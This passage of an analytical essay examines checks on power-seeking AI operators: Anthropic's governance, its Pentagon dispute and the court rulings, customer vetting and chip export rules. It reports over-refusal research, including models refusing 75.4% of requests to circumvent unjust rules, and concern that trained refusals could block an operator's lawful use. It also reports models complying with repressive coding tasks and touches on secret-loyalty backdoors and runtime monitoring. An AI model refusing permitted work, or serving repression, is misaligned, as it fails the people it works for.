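Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Its seven co-founders share control of a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express calculates that after the company's public offering in November 2026, each founder's own holding carried 1.6% of the total vote. Together, then, the seven have about 61% of the votes:

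50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

The founders own only about 22% of the ordinary shares, but their 50.1% of the votes would let them win even if every other shareholder opposed them. Selling some of their ordinary shares would not reduce that percentage. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, however, so Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. This protects against a single founder who seeks power, provided the others notice and object.

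The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it could elect directors who would. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so unlike shareholders they would not profit if he seized power.

Anthropic wrote in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. Protection from investors makes it easier to turn down profitable but dangerous work, but it also removes one way of getting rid of a bad leader. Anthropic warned investors that the structure could make it harder for them to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The trust's control of the board also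 exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring independent directors on the committee that nominates new directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister.

Even after most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, shareholders could not replace the whole board at once. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so shareholders would need two annual elections to replace a majority.

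Nobody has tested whether the trust could prevail in a dispute with Anthropic's founders. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. They wanted to hear that a board would not suddenly throw the company into chaos. Someone worried about power-seekers would instead want to know whether trustees could remove a popular chief executive and make the removal last. As at OpenAI, staff could threaten to leave and investors could threaten to withhold money.

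Directors may at least get better information. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each aim to have an independent board committee review the company's compliance with the administration's AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives a target of 31 January 2027 for the committees to meet, and says the companies also agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety. These steps could help directors notice a problem, but give them no new power over a founder who controls the votes.

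### Why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's own dispute was with a customer, the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

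Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written for, so a promise to act lawfully would not protect people enough. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

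The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful uses. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that such decisions belong to the president, whom voters can remove, and to the American people, not to "unelected tech executives".

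The government also made the practical argument that a commander who relies on an AI system needs to know it will work in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A Lawfare writer who thought the government's response had serious legal problems agreed that Claude's reliability as a military product was a real concern.

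Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the protections in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI says its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. A group of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in a brief.

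One supplier's refusal does little to restrain a buyer who can turn to several others. If four suppliers each independently had a 50% chance of refusing a request, all four would refuse it only about 6% of the time.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. The table compares Lin's ruling with that of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its sources are Lin's order and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

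| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether bad intent matters | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Blocked one designation, most agencies' bans and the wider boycott by contractors | Let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

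Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it. She found little evidence that officials saw the company as dangerous. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The evidence also undermined the government's early claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version before delivery. Such a change would be close to what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, and a buyer would find it hard to rule out. But buyers have the same difficulty with any supplier whose models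 nobody fully understands, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would make such a change.

Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel took the risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these restrictions had already stopped government users from doing what they wanted. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, MeriTalk reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the majority's reading would force a contractor to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

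The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. They held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such a rule may be sensible for buying military equipment, but it does not filter suppliers by motive. It would exclude any supplier that restricts its model, whether conscientious or power-seeking, and accept either kind if it set no limits.

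The case may not be over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as still open in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court has decided whether the military should be allowed to use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should decide.

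### What it cost Anthropic to lose the Pentagon

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, and its shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television the next day that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Evidently a developer can refuse one of the world's largest buyers and still attract enormous investment. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic had many other customers.

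The wider boycott was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. These customers were afraid of what the government might do to them, and had not necessarily changed their minds about Anthropic's character or its products.

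Lin suspended the broader measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. When government lawyers later cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that it had not suffered, she replied that the valuation reflected her injunction. The share offering is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have survived the boycott. It also doesn't show whether the company would have done better without its limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

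Whether the Pentagon's decision is reassuring depends partly on whose power one worries about. People who fear that officials will misuse AI will see a large buyer rewarding suppliers that ask fewer questions, while those who fear the heads of AI companies will see an elected government refusing to let one of them set conditions on its army. The Pentagon and the supplier were not necessarily seeking power in the sense used here, since a sale needs the consent of both, and a supplier may set terms just as a buyer may go elsewhere. The boycott was different because it put pressure on companies that had no part in the disagreement, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order it.

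The dispute may also influence other developers. OpenAI published its own limits on military use in July, so the designation evidently did not deter every supplier from stating limits publicly. But the D.C. Circuit was troubled partly because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training. A developer that wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer now has a reason to put its limits only in the contract, where an official could ignore them more easily than if they were trained into the model.

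## Can vetting operators do what competition does not?

Directors, courts and customers usually have to deal with an operator who already has a powerful AI system. A developer can act earlier, by checking who is asking for access and what they want it for. Such vetting could filter out power-seekers without waiting for them to run their firms badly or lose an election. But this works only if the checks detect something that distinguishes power-seekers from other applicants.

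### How developers check their customers

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. To use its most advanced models, a customer needed a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" because criminals can hijack the account of someone who has passed it.

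The checks have since grown. A business may now have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use of the models, as OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for risk. It can also block accounts used from countries it does not support.

OpenAI is stricter about AI that can find and exploit flaws in software. Its programme for vetted security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. Individuals must pass an identity check that also considers signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to log in. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set 1 September as the start date for this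 requirement. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October to meet it or lose their special access. A key makes it hard for a thief to use a vetted person's account, but OpenAI can't use it to learn what that person wants.

Anthropic at first restricted its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it had picked itself. In April 2026 it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later added about 150 more in 15 countries (CyberScoop, *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. In October it opened applications more widely, with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The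 table compares them with OpenAI's two.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What the developer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business checks, and the intended security work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A further review, with separate approval for the strongest hacking model |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business checks, and a description of the security work |
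| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, and a statement that the organisation does background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Proof of permission to test critical systems, and a review together with the US government |

People who pass these checks get models that refuse much less. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red members can use, completed 95.0%. Vetting of this kind removes a restraint on whoever passes, so approving the wrong person does more harm than it would if the model still refused.

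Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level. It also generally keeps records of what members do so that it can look for misuse. Since few power-seekers will state their intent, these records may be more useful against them than the rule about stated intent.

### Who may rent advanced chips

The US government also vets operators by controlling access to advanced AI chips. It already restricted sales to companies based in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in a datacentre elsewhere. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

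A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a datacentre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips and says the list includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

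Datacentres have to find out who owns their customers. If a datacentre refuses to share what it knows, its supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad. Datacentres that were above the threshold when it took effect have 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, and officials will judge each application case by case. In January the government had imposed a similar duty to vet customers on companies in China that buy such chips directly, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

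This mostly filters by nationality. It may stop a hostile government from renting enough chips to compete with American developers, which matters a great deal to people who fear that government most. But a Chinese drug company with no interest in power faces the same licensing requirement as a firm that works for the secret police, while an American company whose owner wants to subvert elections faces none. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so licensing depends partly on how customers use the chips, but not on their motives.

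### What a respectable applicant can hide

These checks cover identity, location, ownership, legal status and declared use. They can keep out a thief with a false passport or a company under sanctions, but a power-seeker who runs a real company or ministry can truthfully give a name, an address and a lawful purpose. Governments can apply to both developers' programmes, and the early members of OpenAI's included Goldman Sachs, Oracle and other large companies. These organisations may have good reasons for wanting access, but an equally respectable organisation with worse intentions would have the same documents.

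In the odds formula, such checks probably have a ratio close to 1 for power-seekers at the top of established institutions, because they pass about as often as anyone else. The ratio could also be above 1. Anthropic lets a testing firm qualify for Red Team access with a recognised accreditation, while a smaller firm without one needs a year-old registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are sensible ways to identify real security firms, but they favour established organisations. If power-seekers are more common in such organisations than in small firms, the checks will slightly raise their share.

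There is little evidence about how well the vetting works even against ordinary misuse. In 2025 OpenAI said it would remove the accounts of some users in China and North Korea. In 2026 it found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the individual Daybreak Blue members affected and told them to apply again. Even a careful company can get a simple identity check wrong, and judging motives should be far harder.

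A count of banned accounts would help measure fraud and hacking, but it would be of little use for measuring power-seeking, because someone who plans to misuse a model in three years may follow every rule until then. To calculate the filter's ratio, a developer would also need to know how many power-seekers it had approved, which it could not learn from the accounts it had banned.

### If a test for power-seeking existed

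Suppose that someone invents a test for power-seeking and gives it to 10,000 applicants, of whom 100, or 1%, are power-seekers. The test catches 90% of the power-seekers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which makes 90 power-seekers and 495 other people. Only about 15% of those it flags are power-seekers:

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

More than five in six of the people the test flags are not power-seekers, even though the test seems accurate, because power-seekers are such a small share of applicants. The test is still a strong filter, since only ten of the 9,415 people who pass are power-seekers. Choosing 50 operators at random from those who pass, rather than from all applicants, lowers the chance of including at least one power-seeker from about 40% to about 5%.

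Whether the test is good enough depends on what happens to the people it flags. A board with many able candidates for chief executive can turn away 5% of the good ones without much loss. A developer that cut off 495 honest customers to stop 90 power-seekers would disrupt a lot of useful work. The evidence is also too weak to justify sending anyone to prison.

The result also depends heavily on how common power-seekers are among the people who take the test.

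| Power-seekers among applicants | Among those the test flags | Among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

If very powerful posts attract power-seekers, a flag on a candidate for such a post is more likely to be correct than a flag on an ordinary customer. There are also fewer candidates than customers, so examiners can spend more time on each.

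A second test can reduce the number of false accusations. Suppose everyone who fails takes another test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. About 81 power-seekers and 25 others would fail both, so 77% of the people rejected would be power-seekers. But 19 power-seekers would get through instead of 10.

### Personality tests that nobody can fake

Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests of dark traits that are harder to fake than a questionnaire, so that institutions could screen heads of government and chief executives. Former colleagues' opinions are harder to manipulate than questionnaire answers, though a charming candidate may have fooled them too. Brain scans might one day reveal that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when others suffer. But scientists would have to develop the scans with people who have already been diagnosed, and the most dangerous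 people tend to avoid diagnosis.

A test that only the skilful can fake could do less good than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose 60 of the 100 power-seekers are clumsy and 40 are skilful, and the test catches 90% of the clumsy ones but only 20% of the skilful. It would miss 38 power-seekers, 32 of them skilful. The share of power-seekers among those who pass would fall from 1% to 0.4%, but most of the remaining power-seekers would be the ones best able to take control. A perfect test of dark traits would also miss any power-seekers who don't have those traits.

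Althaus and Baumann argue that a public test result everyone trusted might have let people who doubted Hitler, Stalin and Mao act together. Many suspected early on that the three were malevolent, but they had no objective evidence, others could dismiss the accusation as slander, and anyone who made it risked reprisals. Officers deciding whether to resist a coup have a similar problem, since each needs to know what the others think.

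Such tests would invade privacy, and a person who has done nothing wrong might lose a career because of traits they cannot change. Althaus and Baumann reply that existing selection already rewards inborn traits such as intelligence. They also note that an applicant for a top-secret American security clearance accepts interviews with former spouses and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a lie-detector test. Few people would accept this for an ordinary job, but controlling a very powerful AI system could justify it.

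Political abuse is harder to answer. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government might falsely label its opponents psychopaths. A ruler who controlled the test could remove rivals this way, and the label would do more damage if the public trusted the test. Several independent examiners using published methods would make this harder, at least in a country where examiners can safely contradict the government. Companies might simply decline to use the test, since a ruthless executive can be good for business.

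### Bankers and nuclear weapons staff

In many countries, regulators already decide whether a bank's senior managers are "fit and proper", mainly by looking at their honesty, competence and financial record. These checks can exclude someone with a history of fraud. They are less useful against power-seeking, because most people have never had an opportunity to seize power and so have no record of trying or refusing.

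The US armed forces screen the people who handle nuclear weapons, and supervisors keep watching them for signs that they have become unreliable. Nobody may be alone with a weapon. This two-person rule may do more than the screening to keep weapons from going missing. Repeated checks could help with AI too, because an operator's motives can change after approval. A two-person rule for the riskiest uses of a model would limit the damage from people the checks missed.

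Both systems also rely on someone with authority over the person being vetted. A regulator can reject a bank's candidate, and a commander can take an officer off nuclear duty. American law does not require anyone outside an AI developer to approve its chief executive.

### People whom customer checks miss

Customer checks don't cover people who run open-weight models, and further training can remove the models' built-in safeguards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI while people are using it. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. These are one researcher's ratings, though a second person rated seven of the 20 for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five. The ratings support the worry that vetting works best on the people with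 the least power.

Applicants who fail one developer's checks can also go to another. If four developers each independently catch 90% of power-seekers, a power-seeker who applies to all four has a 34% chance of getting at least one approval. If one of the four does no checks, the chance is 100%. Developers could share the names of people they reject, but then a person whom one developer wrongly flagged would lose access everywhere.

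A developer's own leaders never have to apply for access to its models. Anthropic limits how many people at a customer's office can use its least restricted models, but that limit does not apply to Anthropic's chief executive. Vetting customers also gives a developer's leaders more power, because they decide who else gets the strongest systems. Anthropic reviews a few customers jointly with the government, so its leaders do not make those decisions alone. These joint reviews would help against a reckless company, but less against a power-seeking official whom the government supports.

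### Models that refuse to help

A model that refuses to help anyone seize power could restrain people who were never vetted, though its refusals would not determine who becomes an operator. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI says its models should not erode participation in civic life, as Martorell and colleagues note.

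Martorell and colleagues found that models' average refusal rates across all requests to shift power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%. For requests to take power from somebody else, they detected no effect of whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant, although a dominant user could probably do more harm. These rates don't directly measure how well the rules work, because the requests omitted the means the user would employ. Some requests were also for help with ordinary ambitions, such as winning a promotion, so a model that refused every request would be annoying to use.

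The political scientist Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested more clearly authoritarian requests, such as building a system to identify and disrupt protesters. In March 2026 he gave 138 scenarios to five leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Developers' rules therefore seem to work when the purpose of a request is obvious and the developer has tried to enforce them, but a power-seeker can choose a model from a developer that hasn't.

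The models did much worse when the authoritarian purpose was in the surrounding project rather than the request. Hall asked them for routine programming work on systems whose code plainly served repression, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a fault in a database that scored citizens' behaviour. This result matters more than the refusals of direct requests, because a real government would probably divide its work into small technical jobs like these.

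Newer models may do better. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post about a later run of Hall's test on 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But progress has been uneven. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compared models released over about six months and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had begun to refuse 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, up from about zero. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request for persuasion, even on mass murder.

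### When refusals protect the wrong side

People who resist a power-seeker may need AI's help as much as the power-seeker does, and models often refuse them too. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust or absurd, were imposed by an illegitimate authority, or allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. Most of their answers discussed reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, so most of the refusals can't be explained by a failure to understand the problem. If a new dictator bans opposition meetings, a model that treats every rule alike will help the dictator by refusing to help people meet.

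Governments can also influence refusals. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were especially reluctant to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials tolerate much criticism but suppress attempts at collective action. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices caused the pattern.

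The effect extends beyond requests about China. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* tested requests for material criticising the authorities in ten countries. Models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that do not, even though the testers were in Australia. People who live under repressive governments, and those abroad who want to help them, may therefore get less help from AI than critics of democratic leaders.

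Simply making models refuse more often could therefore strengthen whoever is already in power. It would be better to teach them to recognise illegitimate methods, such as fraud, coercion and secrecy, and to notice when a small task serves a larger plan. Hall acknowledges the objection, also raised in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that elected governments should decide which official work is acceptable. A request to improve an online content moderation system could come from a censor or from an agency removing child abuse images, and a model may lack the context to tell them apart.

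A model's refusals do less to restrain its developer's own leaders, because they can influence what it refuses. The rule against helping Anthropic seize power, for example, would restrain Anthropic's leaders only if they could not quietly remove it. According to the CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, developers mostly measure safety in private and against their own standards. Hall acknowledges that his test cannot show what someone inside a government or an AI company could do with special access.
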